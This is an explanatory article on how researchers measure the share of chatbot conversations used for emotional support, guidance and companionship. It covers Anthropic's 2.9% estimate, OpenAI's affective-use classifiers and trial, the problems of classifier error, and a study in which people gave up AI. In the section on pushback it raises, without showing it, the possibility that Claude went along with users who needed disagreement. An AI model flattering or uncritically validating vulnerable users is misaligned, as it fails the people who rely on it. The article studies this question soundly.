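# The share of chatbot conversations used for emotional support and companionship

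## What a share of chatbot use measures

General-purpose chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are designed for many tasks, unlike apps made for companionship. People mostly use them for help with code, drafts and factual questions. Some people also talk to them about personal problems, such as a failing marriage or a bad week, and some talk to them for company. AI companies and outside researchers have tried to measure how common these personal uses are, and they usually report the result as a percentage.

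The percentages differ widely. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Claude's maker, Anthropic, counted 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal exchanges. A document from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly puts requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations. OpenAI has not published the document, but an employee gave it to The New York Times, according to Faisal (2026) in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*.

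The two numbers aren't enough to show whether Claude's users and ChatGPT's users really behave that differently. Any such percentage depends on what researchers classify as emotional or personal, whether they count conversations, messages or people, and whose use they sample.

### Conversations, messages and people

Anthropic counted whole conversations, whatever their length. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), a working paper from OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, labelled single messages. Surveys count people, as in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*.

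Suppose 100 people each have 30 conversations with a chatbot in a month. Of these people, 27 have three emotional conversations each, and the other 73 have none. Each emotional conversation has 20 messages, and every other conversation has 5.

| What the researcher counts | Emotional | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81 | 3,000 | 2.7% |
| Messages | 1,620 | 16,215 | about 10% |
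| People | 27 | 100 | 27% |

All three percentages are correct for the same month. One newspaper could truthfully report that fewer than 3% of conversations are emotional, and another that more than a quarter of users turn to the chatbot for emotional reasons.

The 10% is a little high because it counts every message in an emotional conversation as emotional. A researcher who labels message by message would leave out the "thanks" at the end and the recipe request halfway through. The share of people depends heavily on the length of the study. If the 27 people spread their emotional conversations over the month, a one-week count would miss some of those people, while the share of conversations would stay near 2.7%. A survey question about whether someone has *ever* confided in a chatbot covers the longest period, so it can produce a high figure even where such conversations are rare.

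A share of conversations is easily mistaken for a share of users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% of those conversations were requests for personal guidance. Faisal, apparently referring to this study, makes a different claim, that about 6% of *users* sought personal guidance. Drawing one conversation from each of the 100 invented people would turn up an emotional one 2.7 times on average, not 27 times, because most of the 27 people's conversations are ordinary. The filter does stop a few very active accounts from dominating the sample.

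The gap between 2.9% and 15% probably comes from differences in the sample, the definition, or both, rather than the unit, since both figures are supposed to be shares of conversations.

### Whose use

Anthropic took its 2.9% from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, which only adults may hold. Those people use Claude for a particular mix of things, and building web and mobile applications alone accounted for over 10% of the million Claude.ai conversations analysed in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

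Programming lowers the emotional share by adding to the total number of conversations. Suppose the 100 invented people take up coding and have another 30 conversations each. Their 81 emotional conversations are now 81 out of 6,000, or 1.35%. The share has halved, even though they confide in the chatbot as much as before. So a lower figure for Claude than for ChatGPT might mean that Claude's users confide in it less, or only that they use it more for coding.

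The sample also depends on the product. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and cautions that platforms built for roleplay or companionship may show very different patterns.

### How a classifier labels millions of conversations

The studies rely on classifiers, which here are language models that researchers have prompted to assign a conversation or message to a category. Paying people to read millions of private chats would cost too much, and few users would want companies to do it.

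A researcher writes a question and a list of permitted answers. Software sends these to the model with the transcript of one conversation, and the model returns only an answer, such as "yes" or "coaching, interpersonal advice". The software repeats this for every conversation in the sample, adds up the answers and shows staff the totals.

Anthropic's tool for this work is Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It can also group conversations without a fixed list of categories. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. The tool discards clusters that come from too few accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again leaving out private details, and a final automated check removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues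 put the cost of running the whole process on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

Clusters are useful for finding out what people talk about, but poor for measuring how often they talk about it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The company recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

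To test how accurately Clio labels conversations, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for topics, but it provides little evidence about emotion. The paper never tested judgments about a user's emotional state, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the paper's accuracy figures for them.

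A badly worded question can distort results more than an occasional wrong answer, because it can push every borderline case in the same direction. A model that must answer will do so even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of asking a model about each user's attitude to running. The model might classify someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, on the assumption that readers prefer to sit still. A question about distress can produce the same kind of error if it doesn't allow "none" as an answer.

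These mistakes are also hard to notice, because nobody can read the underlying conversations to see what went wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this problem in a pilot in which outside academics put their own questions to the tool. The academics tested their wording on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the University of Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the phrasing had spoiled them.

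### Three hard cases

Three published definitions illustrate how much a measured share depends on wording. In 2025, Anthropic defined an affective conversation as a personal exchange motivated by emotional or psychological needs. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) contains the exact prompts. The second definition is the list of topics in the ChatGPT study, which a GitHub user, cipherself (2025), copied from the paper into *openai-classifier-prompts*. Anthropic's 2026 definition of personal guidance covers people asking what they specifically should do in their personal lives and excludes general questions.

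Before looking for emotion, Anthropic's 2025 classifier screened out conversations that were mainly requests for content, and the company gave cover letters as an example. This excluded a job seeker's request for a cover letter from the affective count, however anxious the applicant was. If the applicant spent most of the chat on the fear of another rejection, the conversation could still count, because it would no longer be mainly about a document and Anthropic's description of counselling includes vocational problems.

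In the ChatGPT study, a request for a cover letter counts as personal writing, while "I'm feeling worried" counts as relationships and personal reflection. Each message gets one label, so a single conversation could add to both categories. The definition of personal guidance includes "should I apply?" but not "write my cover letter."

Asking a chatbot about a partner's text message is ordinary use. The most common use of AI in the search for romance is having a chatbot draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies, according to *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn's Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle.

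Anthropic's 2025 classifier would probably label a question about what a text reading "fine." means as interpersonal advice, and therefore as affective. The company's public definition requires an emotional or psychological motive, but the prompt's line on interpersonal advice mentions only guidance on "relationships, communication, and social skills", so the question could count even if the user was calm. Anthropic's software ignored attachments, so if the user uploaded a screenshot of the text, the classifier never received it.

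The ChatGPT topic list puts "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do" under relationships. If the same user then asks ChatGPT to write her an apology, that message probably goes under personal writing, where the list already has an apology to a boss. Under Anthropic's definition of personal guidance, "what do I do about this text?" qualifies, but "what does he mean by it?" is borderline. Anthropic may apply this definition loosely, since one of its examples of relationship guidance is a person who asked whether their own texts were anxious and clingy.

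All three definitions exclude a conversation in which the user asks for a short story about lovers and just reads the result. Anthropic treated non-interactive fiction as content, and the ChatGPT study has a separate category for fiction. A classifier that follows the instructions will not count the conversation even if the user put their own heartbreak into the request.

The definitions differ on romantic roleplay, in which the user and the chatbot play lovers. Anthropic counted it as affective if the user sent at least four messages. The ChatGPT study classed it as games and role play, a category whose examples include "I want you to be my AI girlfriend", a chat with a Klingon and a game of naming opposites. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the study's figures as 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection and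 0.4% for games and role play. The 1.9% is therefore not a full count of emotional use on ChatGPT, because it excludes romantic roleplay.

### Support, guidance and companionship

Much of the confusion comes from using one name for different activities. Emotional support is help with a feeling, when the user wants to calm down, cope or have someone listen. Personal guidance is advice on what the user should do in their own life, whether or not the matter is emotional. In companionship, the user wants something from the chatbot itself, such as friendship, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection.

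Someone who writes that they haven't stopped crying since the funeral wants support and has no decision to make. Someone who asks which of two credit cards to pay off first wants guidance and may have no strong feelings about it. (Credit card debt and medication doses both came up in Anthropic's guidance study.) Someone who tells the chatbot about their day every evening because they enjoy it wants company and may not have a problem.

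A single conversation can fit several categories. Anthropic's 2025 study let its classifier choose more than one, and most conversations in every affective category except sexual roleplay also counted as personal advice. Long counselling or coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, though the user had come for something else. Anthropic also suspected that its tool had filed some requests for romantic advice under companionship. Its definition of companionship includes seeking "social support", which blurs the line between companionship and emotional support.

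Overlap justifies giving a conversation more than one label, but not merging the labels, because some of these activities are far more common than others. Labeling the reported 15% for life advice as "companionship" would suggest that about one in seven ChatGPT conversations is with an artificial friend. When Anthropic counted companionship and roleplay separately, the two together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations.

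Guidance and companionship also raise different worries. A chatbot giving guidance may take a user's side in a quarrel after hearing only their account. People worry more about companionship leading users to depend on the chatbot for their emotional needs. A total that combines the two uses is a poor measure of how many people face either problem.

Readers also can't add or subtract the published figures. Anthropic's 2.9% for affective conversations is only partly included in its roughly 6% for personal guidance, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of practical questions. The mourner belongs only in the affective count and the person with two credit cards only in the guidance count, while someone who asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage belongs in both.

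## Affective conversations: how Anthropic reached 2.9%

Anthropic's 2.9% is the share of Claude.ai conversations that a language model placed in at least one of six categories. The company wrote the category definitions, ran the model on about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, and had people check the model's labels on 100 other conversations.

### The six categories

The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shortened from Anthropic's prompt, its options were:

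| Category | What counts | What the prompt rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal advice | Guidance on relationships, communication and social skills | Nothing |
| Coaching | Building personal strengths, growth or well-being, where no disorder is involved | Technical help, business advice, sports coaching |
| Psychotherapy or counselling | Help with troubling emotions, thoughts or behaviour, or with personal problems such as a marriage or a job | Work about therapy, such as case summaries or advertisements for a practice |
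| Companionship | Seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or emotional connection from Claude or a character it plays | Nothing |
| Romantic roleplay | Roleplay centred on affection or love, such as dating or having a crush | Nothing |
| Sexual roleplay | Roleplay with detailed descriptions of sexual acts | Mere kissing, hugs or romantic interest |

A seventh option, "other", took everything else, including requests for help with a comforting message to someone else.

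Anthropic originally listed psychotherapy and counselling separately, but merged them when the model's labels overlapped in a pilot. It allowed several labels per conversation because people bring up several problems at once. Someone unhappy at work might ask how to handle a colleague, how to get ahead and whether their exhaustion is burnout. Human raters struggled to agree on exact labels for chats like that.

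Most of the affective conversations were interpersonal advice or coaching. A calm question about a relationship can count as interpersonal advice, so the 2.9% does not measure the share of conversations in which someone is in distress.

### From 4.5 million conversations to 131,484

Anthropic started with a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts, dated 6 to 18 April 2025. Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways to draw such a sample for Clio. Analysts can pick conversations at random, or they can pick Claude's replies at random and then fetch the conversations containing them, which favours long conversations. The 2025 appendix doesn't specify which method Anthropic used. If emotional conversations run longer than average, picking replies would have raised their share.

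Haiku then screened out conversations that were mainly content creation, because an early pilot had found that many conversations that looked like coaching or counselling were really requests for advertisements for coaching businesses, sample assessment reports or edits to fiction. Requests for help with a personal letter to a friend could pass this screen.

Anthropic ran the remaining conversations through the six-category prompt. It kept those with at least one affective label, but kept roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages. That left 131,484 conversations.

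Dividing 131,484 by 4,459,238 gives 2.95%, so the denominator still includes the content-creation chats. That is the right total for a claim about all use of Claude, but a reader might easily assume that Anthropic had excluded those chats from both the numerator and the denominator. Anthropic did not publish their share of the sample, but if it were a quarter, affective conversations would be 3.9% of the rest.

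Companionship and roleplay together came to less than 0.5% of all conversations, or fewer than about 22,300 in the sample. Romantic and sexual roleplay came to less than 0.1%, or fewer than about 4,500. Under the four-message rule, a user who asks Claude to play a girlfriend, gets a refusal and gives up after two messages isn't counted. The roleplay figure therefore measures sustained roleplay on a service that discourages it, and is a poor measure of how many people wanted it.

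Anthropic ran the analysis through Clio. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy safeguards on 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions, although the judge was a prompted language model. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that such safeguards are enough, having extracted details of invented medical chats from a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but extremely difficult in practice.

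### Checking the labels

Anthropic tested its prompts on WildChat and revised them until the model matched human labels more than 80% of the time. In a later pilot with outside academics, Anthropic (2026) found that this did not guarantee the same agreement on real Claude traffic.

For the final check, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. The raters had first practised on 11 conversations and settled their disagreements. Anthropic reports that the model's labels matched the raters' 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation and 84.3% of the time on its affective type.

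Agreement is a poor test for a rare category, though. In a random sample where 3 conversations in 100 are affective, a classifier that labelled everything "other" would agree with the human raters 97% of the time without finding a single affective conversation. The 84.3% may also understate how well the model identified affective conversations, since some of the disagreements were probably about whether a chat was coaching or counselling, which makes no difference to the 2.9%. The agreement rate doesn't show how often the model missed an affective conversation or how often it flagged an ordinary one, and a reader would need both to judge the 2.9%.

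A hundred conversations are too few to measure how often the model wrongly flags ordinary ones. Suppose 97 were ordinary and the model got them all right. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So the model might still wrongly flag about 3% of ordinary conversations, enough to produce the entire 2.9%. People who send in feedback or report bugs also may not have typical conversations.

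Anthropic also checked whether the six categories left much out. It separately asked Haiku whether each of 116,015 conversations that had passed the content-creation screen was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations Haiku flagged as significant, 86% also had at least one of the six affective labels. The other 14% often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had meant to exclude.

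This check is useful evidence about the definitions but weaker evidence about accuracy. The same model answered both questions, so an emotional conversation that it misread twice would not be counted as a miss. The check also leaves out any affective conversation that the content-creation screen had wrongly removed. Anthropic did not report the reverse figure, the fraction of labelled conversations that were emotionally significant, which would have given some idea of the false positives.

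### How errors change the share

The effect of classifier errors on a share is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the fraction of truly affective conversations that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, the fraction of all other conversations that it wrongly flags. The observed share is made up of correct and wrong flags:

observed share = *s* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

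true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test wrongly flagged about 3% of people without HIV, and the corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%.

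For Claude, the observed share is 2.95%. Anthropic published neither *s* nor *f*. The 86% from the coverage check can stand in for *s*, with the reservations above, but any value of *f* is a guess. These results are therefore illustrations, not estimates:

| False-positive rate (*f*) | True affective share, if *s* = 0.86 | Flagged conversations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | none |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | about 16% |
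| 1% | 2.3% | about 33% |
| 2% | 1.1% | about 67% |

To illustrate the last row, suppose about 1,130 of 100,000 conversations are truly affective. The classifier correctly flags roughly 970 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 98,870, or nearly 2,000. The total is about 2,950 conversations, which matches the 2.9% Anthropic observed, but two-thirds of those flagged are not affective.

False positives matter so much because there are so many ordinary conversations that could be misclassified. Missed conversations matter less. With *f* at 0.5%, raising *s* from 0.7 to 1 lowers the estimated true share only from 3.5% to 2.5%.

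Edwards and colleagues suggest that when nobody has measured a classifier's error rates, researchers try a range of plausible values and discard any that are inconsistent with the observed share. Here, the false-positive rate can't be above 2.95%, because the classifier would then have flagged more conversations than it did.

The false-positive rate is unlikely to be zero either. The counselling prompt excludes case summaries and other work about therapy. Yet among the conversations classified as counselling, Anthropic found people using Claude to write clinical documentation, draft assessment materials and handle administrative tasks. At least some of these look like false positives. Nothing published shows whether such mistakes amount to 0.1% of ordinary conversations or 2%.

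The smaller categories are even more exposed. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of what users see truly breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the flagged content wrong. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations, so a similarly tiny error rate could account for all of it. Anthropic itself suspected that one cluster under romantic roleplay was really relationship advice. (A mix-up of that kind changes the breakdown but not the 2.9%, because both categories are affective.)

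Pinterest uses a better check. It compares the model's labels with human ones on a random subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, so it can estimate both error rates. Anthropic would need thousands of human-labelled conversations to do this for a category as rare as affective use. To get them, either its staff would have to read private chats or many more users would have to volunteer theirs.

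Even so, classifier error is unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.9% and the 15% reported for life advice on ChatGPT. With no false positives, the classifier would have had to miss about four out of five affective conversations for the true share to reach 15%. But the true share could well be 1% or 4%, so small differences between studies shouldn't carry much weight.

### Pushback and emotional tone

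Anthropic also measured how often Claude pushed back on what users asked for or said, counting both refusals and milder resistance, such as challenging a user's harsh remarks about themselves. It found pushback in fewer than 10% of companionship, counselling, coaching and interpersonal advice conversations. In coaching, pushback often followed requests for dangerous weight-loss advice. In counselling, it often followed users expressing an intention to harm themselves, or asking for a diagnosis or professional therapy, which Claude can't provide.

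A low rate of pushback could mean that most people asked for reasonable things, or that Claude went along with users who needed someone to disagree with them. Anthropic acknowledged that people might get used to a kind of unconditional support they rarely get from other people. To find out whether Claude pushed back when it should have, researchers would have to judge how many conversations called for pushback and then count how many of those got it, but Anthropic only counted the conversations that got it.

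The validation doesn't help much here. Human raters and the model agreed about pushback 89.8% of the time, but a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored higher if fewer than 10% of the test conversations contained pushback. The proportion may well have been higher, since people often send feedback because something went wrong, but Anthropic did not report it.

To measure changes in emotional tone, Anthropic compared the first three user messages with the last three in conversations that had at least six. Haiku rated the wording on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", which Anthropic converted to numbers from −1 to +1. On average, conversations in all four supportive categories ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change. Large swings in either direction were uncommon, which matters because a small average improvement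 could otherwise have hidden a group of users who became much more upset.

The scores describe users' wording rather than how they felt. Under the prompt, the model had to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. In the prompt's example, a user who feels peace when thinking about death is rated positive, though a clinician would probably be alarmed.

The wording could also improve for reasons unrelated to Claude's help. People tend to open with the problem, so their first messages are likely to be the gloomiest, and Anthropic notes that they may discuss it in more neutral language later. Some will finish by saying thank you. The comparison also excludes anyone who got upset and left after four messages. Without a comparison group, such as people who wrote about the same problems in a diary, it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to Claude.

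The classifier's accuracy on standard tests was decent. It correctly sorted 92.4% of film reviews into positive and negative, and 67.6% of tweets into three groups, a task on which the best published system scored 73.4%. But film reviews and tweets aren't much like conversations about personal problems such as divorce.

Anthropic called the lack of a clear downward spiral reassuring, but cautioned that it had not measured lasting benefits or emotional dependence. The result is some evidence that these conversations don't typically make people sound worse. It does not show whether they felt better the next day, and it provides very little evidence about rare but serious harm. The study did not examine whether Claude reinforces delusions, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is consequential.

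### Heavy users and people outside the sample

The 2.9% figure doesn't come from a handful of very active users. Anthropic checked for this and found that users averaged no more than 1.15 sampled conversations each in any affective category.

That doesn't mean heavy users are rare, because a random sample contains only some of each person's conversations. Suppose Anthropic had sampled one conversation in fifty. Someone who had 50 emotional conversations in those thirteen days would appear about once, just like someone who had confided in Claude a single time. Anthropic also cautions that such users may exist even though they did not drive the result. It did not analyze individual users over time, so it also could not study emotional dependence.

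The sample is also limited to adults on consumer accounts over less than two weeks in the spring of 2025, so it can't show what teenagers do or whether habits have changed since. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, which gives people who want a romantic partner from a chatbot good reason to use another service. The study covers only text, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI found emotional topics more common in voice conversations.

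## Emotional cues in ChatGPT and users' well-being

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's analysis of conversations on its platform and a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. A few months before Anthropic published its count, the two organisations had covered much of what it left out. They studied voice conversations, followed heavy users for up to three months and measured loneliness with questionnaires.

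### What the 25 classifiers detect

OpenAI's classifiers detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT calling the user "honey", but don't determine what the conversation was for. If someone finishes an hour of spreadsheet work by typing "You're a great friend", the classifier for affectionate language should flag the conversation, although Anthropic's classifier would probably label it "other". Calm requests for interpersonal advice, which Anthropic counted, may contain no emotional cues.

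The classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. Twenty narrower ones look for specific cues. Twelve of these check the user's messages, six check ChatGPT's replies, and two check a message and its reply together for cues such as either side proposing a title like "girlfriend".

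A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned "yes". OpenAI therefore needed about 36 million classifications, instead of the more than 75 million required to run all 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. However, if the broad classifiers miss a conversation, the narrow ones never run on it.

Long conversations cause a different problem. In the trial, the software checked messages one at a time and flagged the whole conversation if any message contained the cue. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages. It will then flag about 5% of five-message conversations that contain no cue, and about 18% of twenty-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this. For a conversation with *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, they calculated the chance that a random draw of *K* messages would include at least one flagged message, where *K* is the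 length of a standard conversation:

adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *K* is 5, a twenty-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.25 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat, but they still showed more cues than everyone else. (For the main platform analysis, OpenAI judged each conversation in a single query instead.)

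OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and published no error rates, so its estimates of how often rare cues appear are as uncertain as Anthropic's figure for roleplay. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the estimates themselves, as long as the classifier makes similar mistakes in each group.

### Voice users and heavy users

OpenAI first ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most cues were 3 to 10 times as frequent in voice conversations as in text. They were slightly more frequent in Standard Voice Mode, which transcribes speech and reads out a text model's reply, than in Advanced Voice Mode, where a single model handles the audio directly.

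Talking aloud might make people more emotional, or people who want an emotional conversation might choose to talk aloud. The trial's results favour the second explanation. When researchers assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues, and ChatGPT's replies contained more of them in text than in either voice setting.

The larger analysis covered over 3 million conversations, all in Advanced Voice Mode. Each day, OpenAI identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added them to a group of heavy users, whom it continued to follow. It compared this group with a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some, such as the one for pet names in ChatGPT's replies, more than twice as often.

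Even among heavy users, most people rarely triggered any given cue. In OpenAI's closer analysis of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, the typical person triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of conversations or never for most cues. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a small number of people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI ranked users separately for each cue, so the top tenth isn't the same group for every cue.

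An average can't show this kind of concentration. If a cue appears in 3% of conversations, every user could be showing it in 3% of their conversations, or one user in twenty could be showing it in 60% of theirs while the rest never do. A company worried about dependence would need to respond quite differently in each case. Heavy use is also a poor measure of emotional use, since someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours could be practising Spanish.

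OpenAI also checked whether emotional cues became more common for individual heavy users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most trends were flat or downward, but for a small group, cues appeared in a growing fraction of conversations. OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged this or something had changed in those people's lives.

OpenAI surveyed users about how they saw ChatGPT and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Only a minority of both heavy users and other users considered it a friend, although heavy users were slightly more likely to. OpenAI could compare survey answers with conversations for around 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues. This is modest evidence that the classifiers detect something real. The survey probably missed many voice users, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on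 the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

### Does this agree with Anthropic's 2.9%?

Anthropic and OpenAI both found that most conversations have little emotional content. Anthropic wrote that its 2.9% figure "aligns" with OpenAI's earlier research, but that is true only loosely, because Phang and colleagues give no comparable share of all ChatGPT conversations.

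The paper reports a separate rate for each cue, but the rates can't be added together because the cues overlap too much. The largest data set contains no text conversations. The set of 398,707 conversations includes text, but the paper doesn't show that its mix of voice and text matches actual use.

The overall rate depends heavily on the proportions of text and voice conversations. Suppose a cue appears in 1% of text conversations and 5% of voice conversations. If voice makes up a twentieth of all conversations, the overall rate is 1.2%. If voice makes up half, it is 3%. So the ChatGPT study is compatible with Anthropic's figure, but it would have been about as compatible with a figure of 1% or 6%.

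### What the trial could test

Unlike the platform data, the trial let researchers decide how people would use ChatGPT and measure their well-being before and after. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The team recruited 2,539 people, gave them special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but only 981 finished.

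The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a formal and distant one) and one of three tasks. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Others got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. About 109 people finished the study in each of the nine conditions.

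| Outcome | What the questionnaire covers | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling socially isolated | 1–4 | Start of the study |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | Signs such as intense longing and loss of autonomy | 1–5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control | 1–5 | End of week 1 |

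Any dependence that developed in the first week is therefore part of the starting score.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks and also socialised less. The trial had no group that went without AI for the month, so there is no way to know whether ChatGPT caused either change. Phang and colleagues list this as something they would fix if they ran the trial again.

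The trial was better suited to comparing voice and text, but Phang and colleagues' summaries of the results contradict each other. In one, they write that voice users had less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users after adjusting for time spent. In another, they write that the difference "largely goes away" after the same adjustment.

According to the revised abstract of the full report, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The trial therefore does not show that voice improved well-being, as claimed earlier, or that personal conversations made people lonelier.

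There was also good reason to distrust the comparison adjusted for time spent, because the assigned mode can change how much time people spend. The most common condition among the heaviest users was the engaging voice with no set task, so the voice may well have drawn some people into talking longer. A voice user and a text user who both spent ten hours may then be different kinds of people, because the voice may have drawn in the voice user, while the text user stayed that long without it. Random assignment therefore no longer makes the comparison fair.

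The mode may still make a difference, even though the trial found no significant effects. With roughly 327 people in each mode, the trial could have missed a small effect, and people who mostly did just their five minutes a day may not have had enough exposure for a larger one. Most people who enrolled didn't finish, so the result applies best to those willing to complete a month of daily tasks and surveys.

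### Why time spent is harder to interpret

Fang and colleagues found consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use ChatGPT more, whatever their trial condition. The heaviest users socialised less by the end than at the start and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and change in socialising over the month was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (0.217 squared). The association is real but weak, and because the study did not assign people to be heavy users, it does not show that heavy use caused the change.

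Socialising less could easily lead people to use ChatGPT more, rather than the other way round. Someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may see fewer friends and fill the empty evenings with ChatGPT, in which case the breakup would have caused both changes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much people socialised at the start, which accounts for some differences between light and heavy users but not for what happened to them during the month.

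People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. People who were lonelier at the start also showed more emotional cues in their conversations. So a company that found unusually lonely people among its heaviest users could not conclude that its chatbot had made them lonely.

Regression to the mean also complicates the results. A questionnaire score reflects a person's usual life plus whatever happened that week. Someone who answers after an unusually quiet week gets a low score for socialising and will probably score higher a month later without any help. The trial data fit this pattern, with high starting scores tending to fall and low ones tending to rise for all four outcomes.

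Regression to the mean makes it risky to credit ChatGPT when people who began the month badly ended it better. But it does not explain the decline among heavy users. They started with somewhat lower socialising scores, so it should have raised their scores and, if anything, made the decline look slightly smaller.

The questionnaire on problematic use covers preoccupation and loss of control, so people who use ChatGPT a lot would tend to score higher almost by definition. The association with socialising is more informative because seeing friends is separate from using ChatGPT.

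### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) supplied the comparison that the trial lacked in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, which would catch anyone who switched to a phone.

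Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), a difference roughly large enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

People in the 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. They did not spend significantly less time working. Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly either, so the benefit seems to have been mostly social.

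Giving up AI apparently left these people a little less lonely, which is surprising because they had used it mainly for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges between people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they could no longer ask a chatbot. In the written answers, 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers also found that people who were socialising more after a week tended to be less lonely at the end. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't randomly assign people to socialise.

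Participants in the experiment knew they were giving up AI, and those who expected a break from technology to help them may have reported feeling less lonely for that reason. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, but a one-day break is unlikely to create the same expectations as a two-week one.

Drop-out also differed between the groups. The final survey was completed by 85.9% of the 14-day group and 74.3% of the one-day group, possibly because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for drop-out, but the adjustment can only account for differences they measured.

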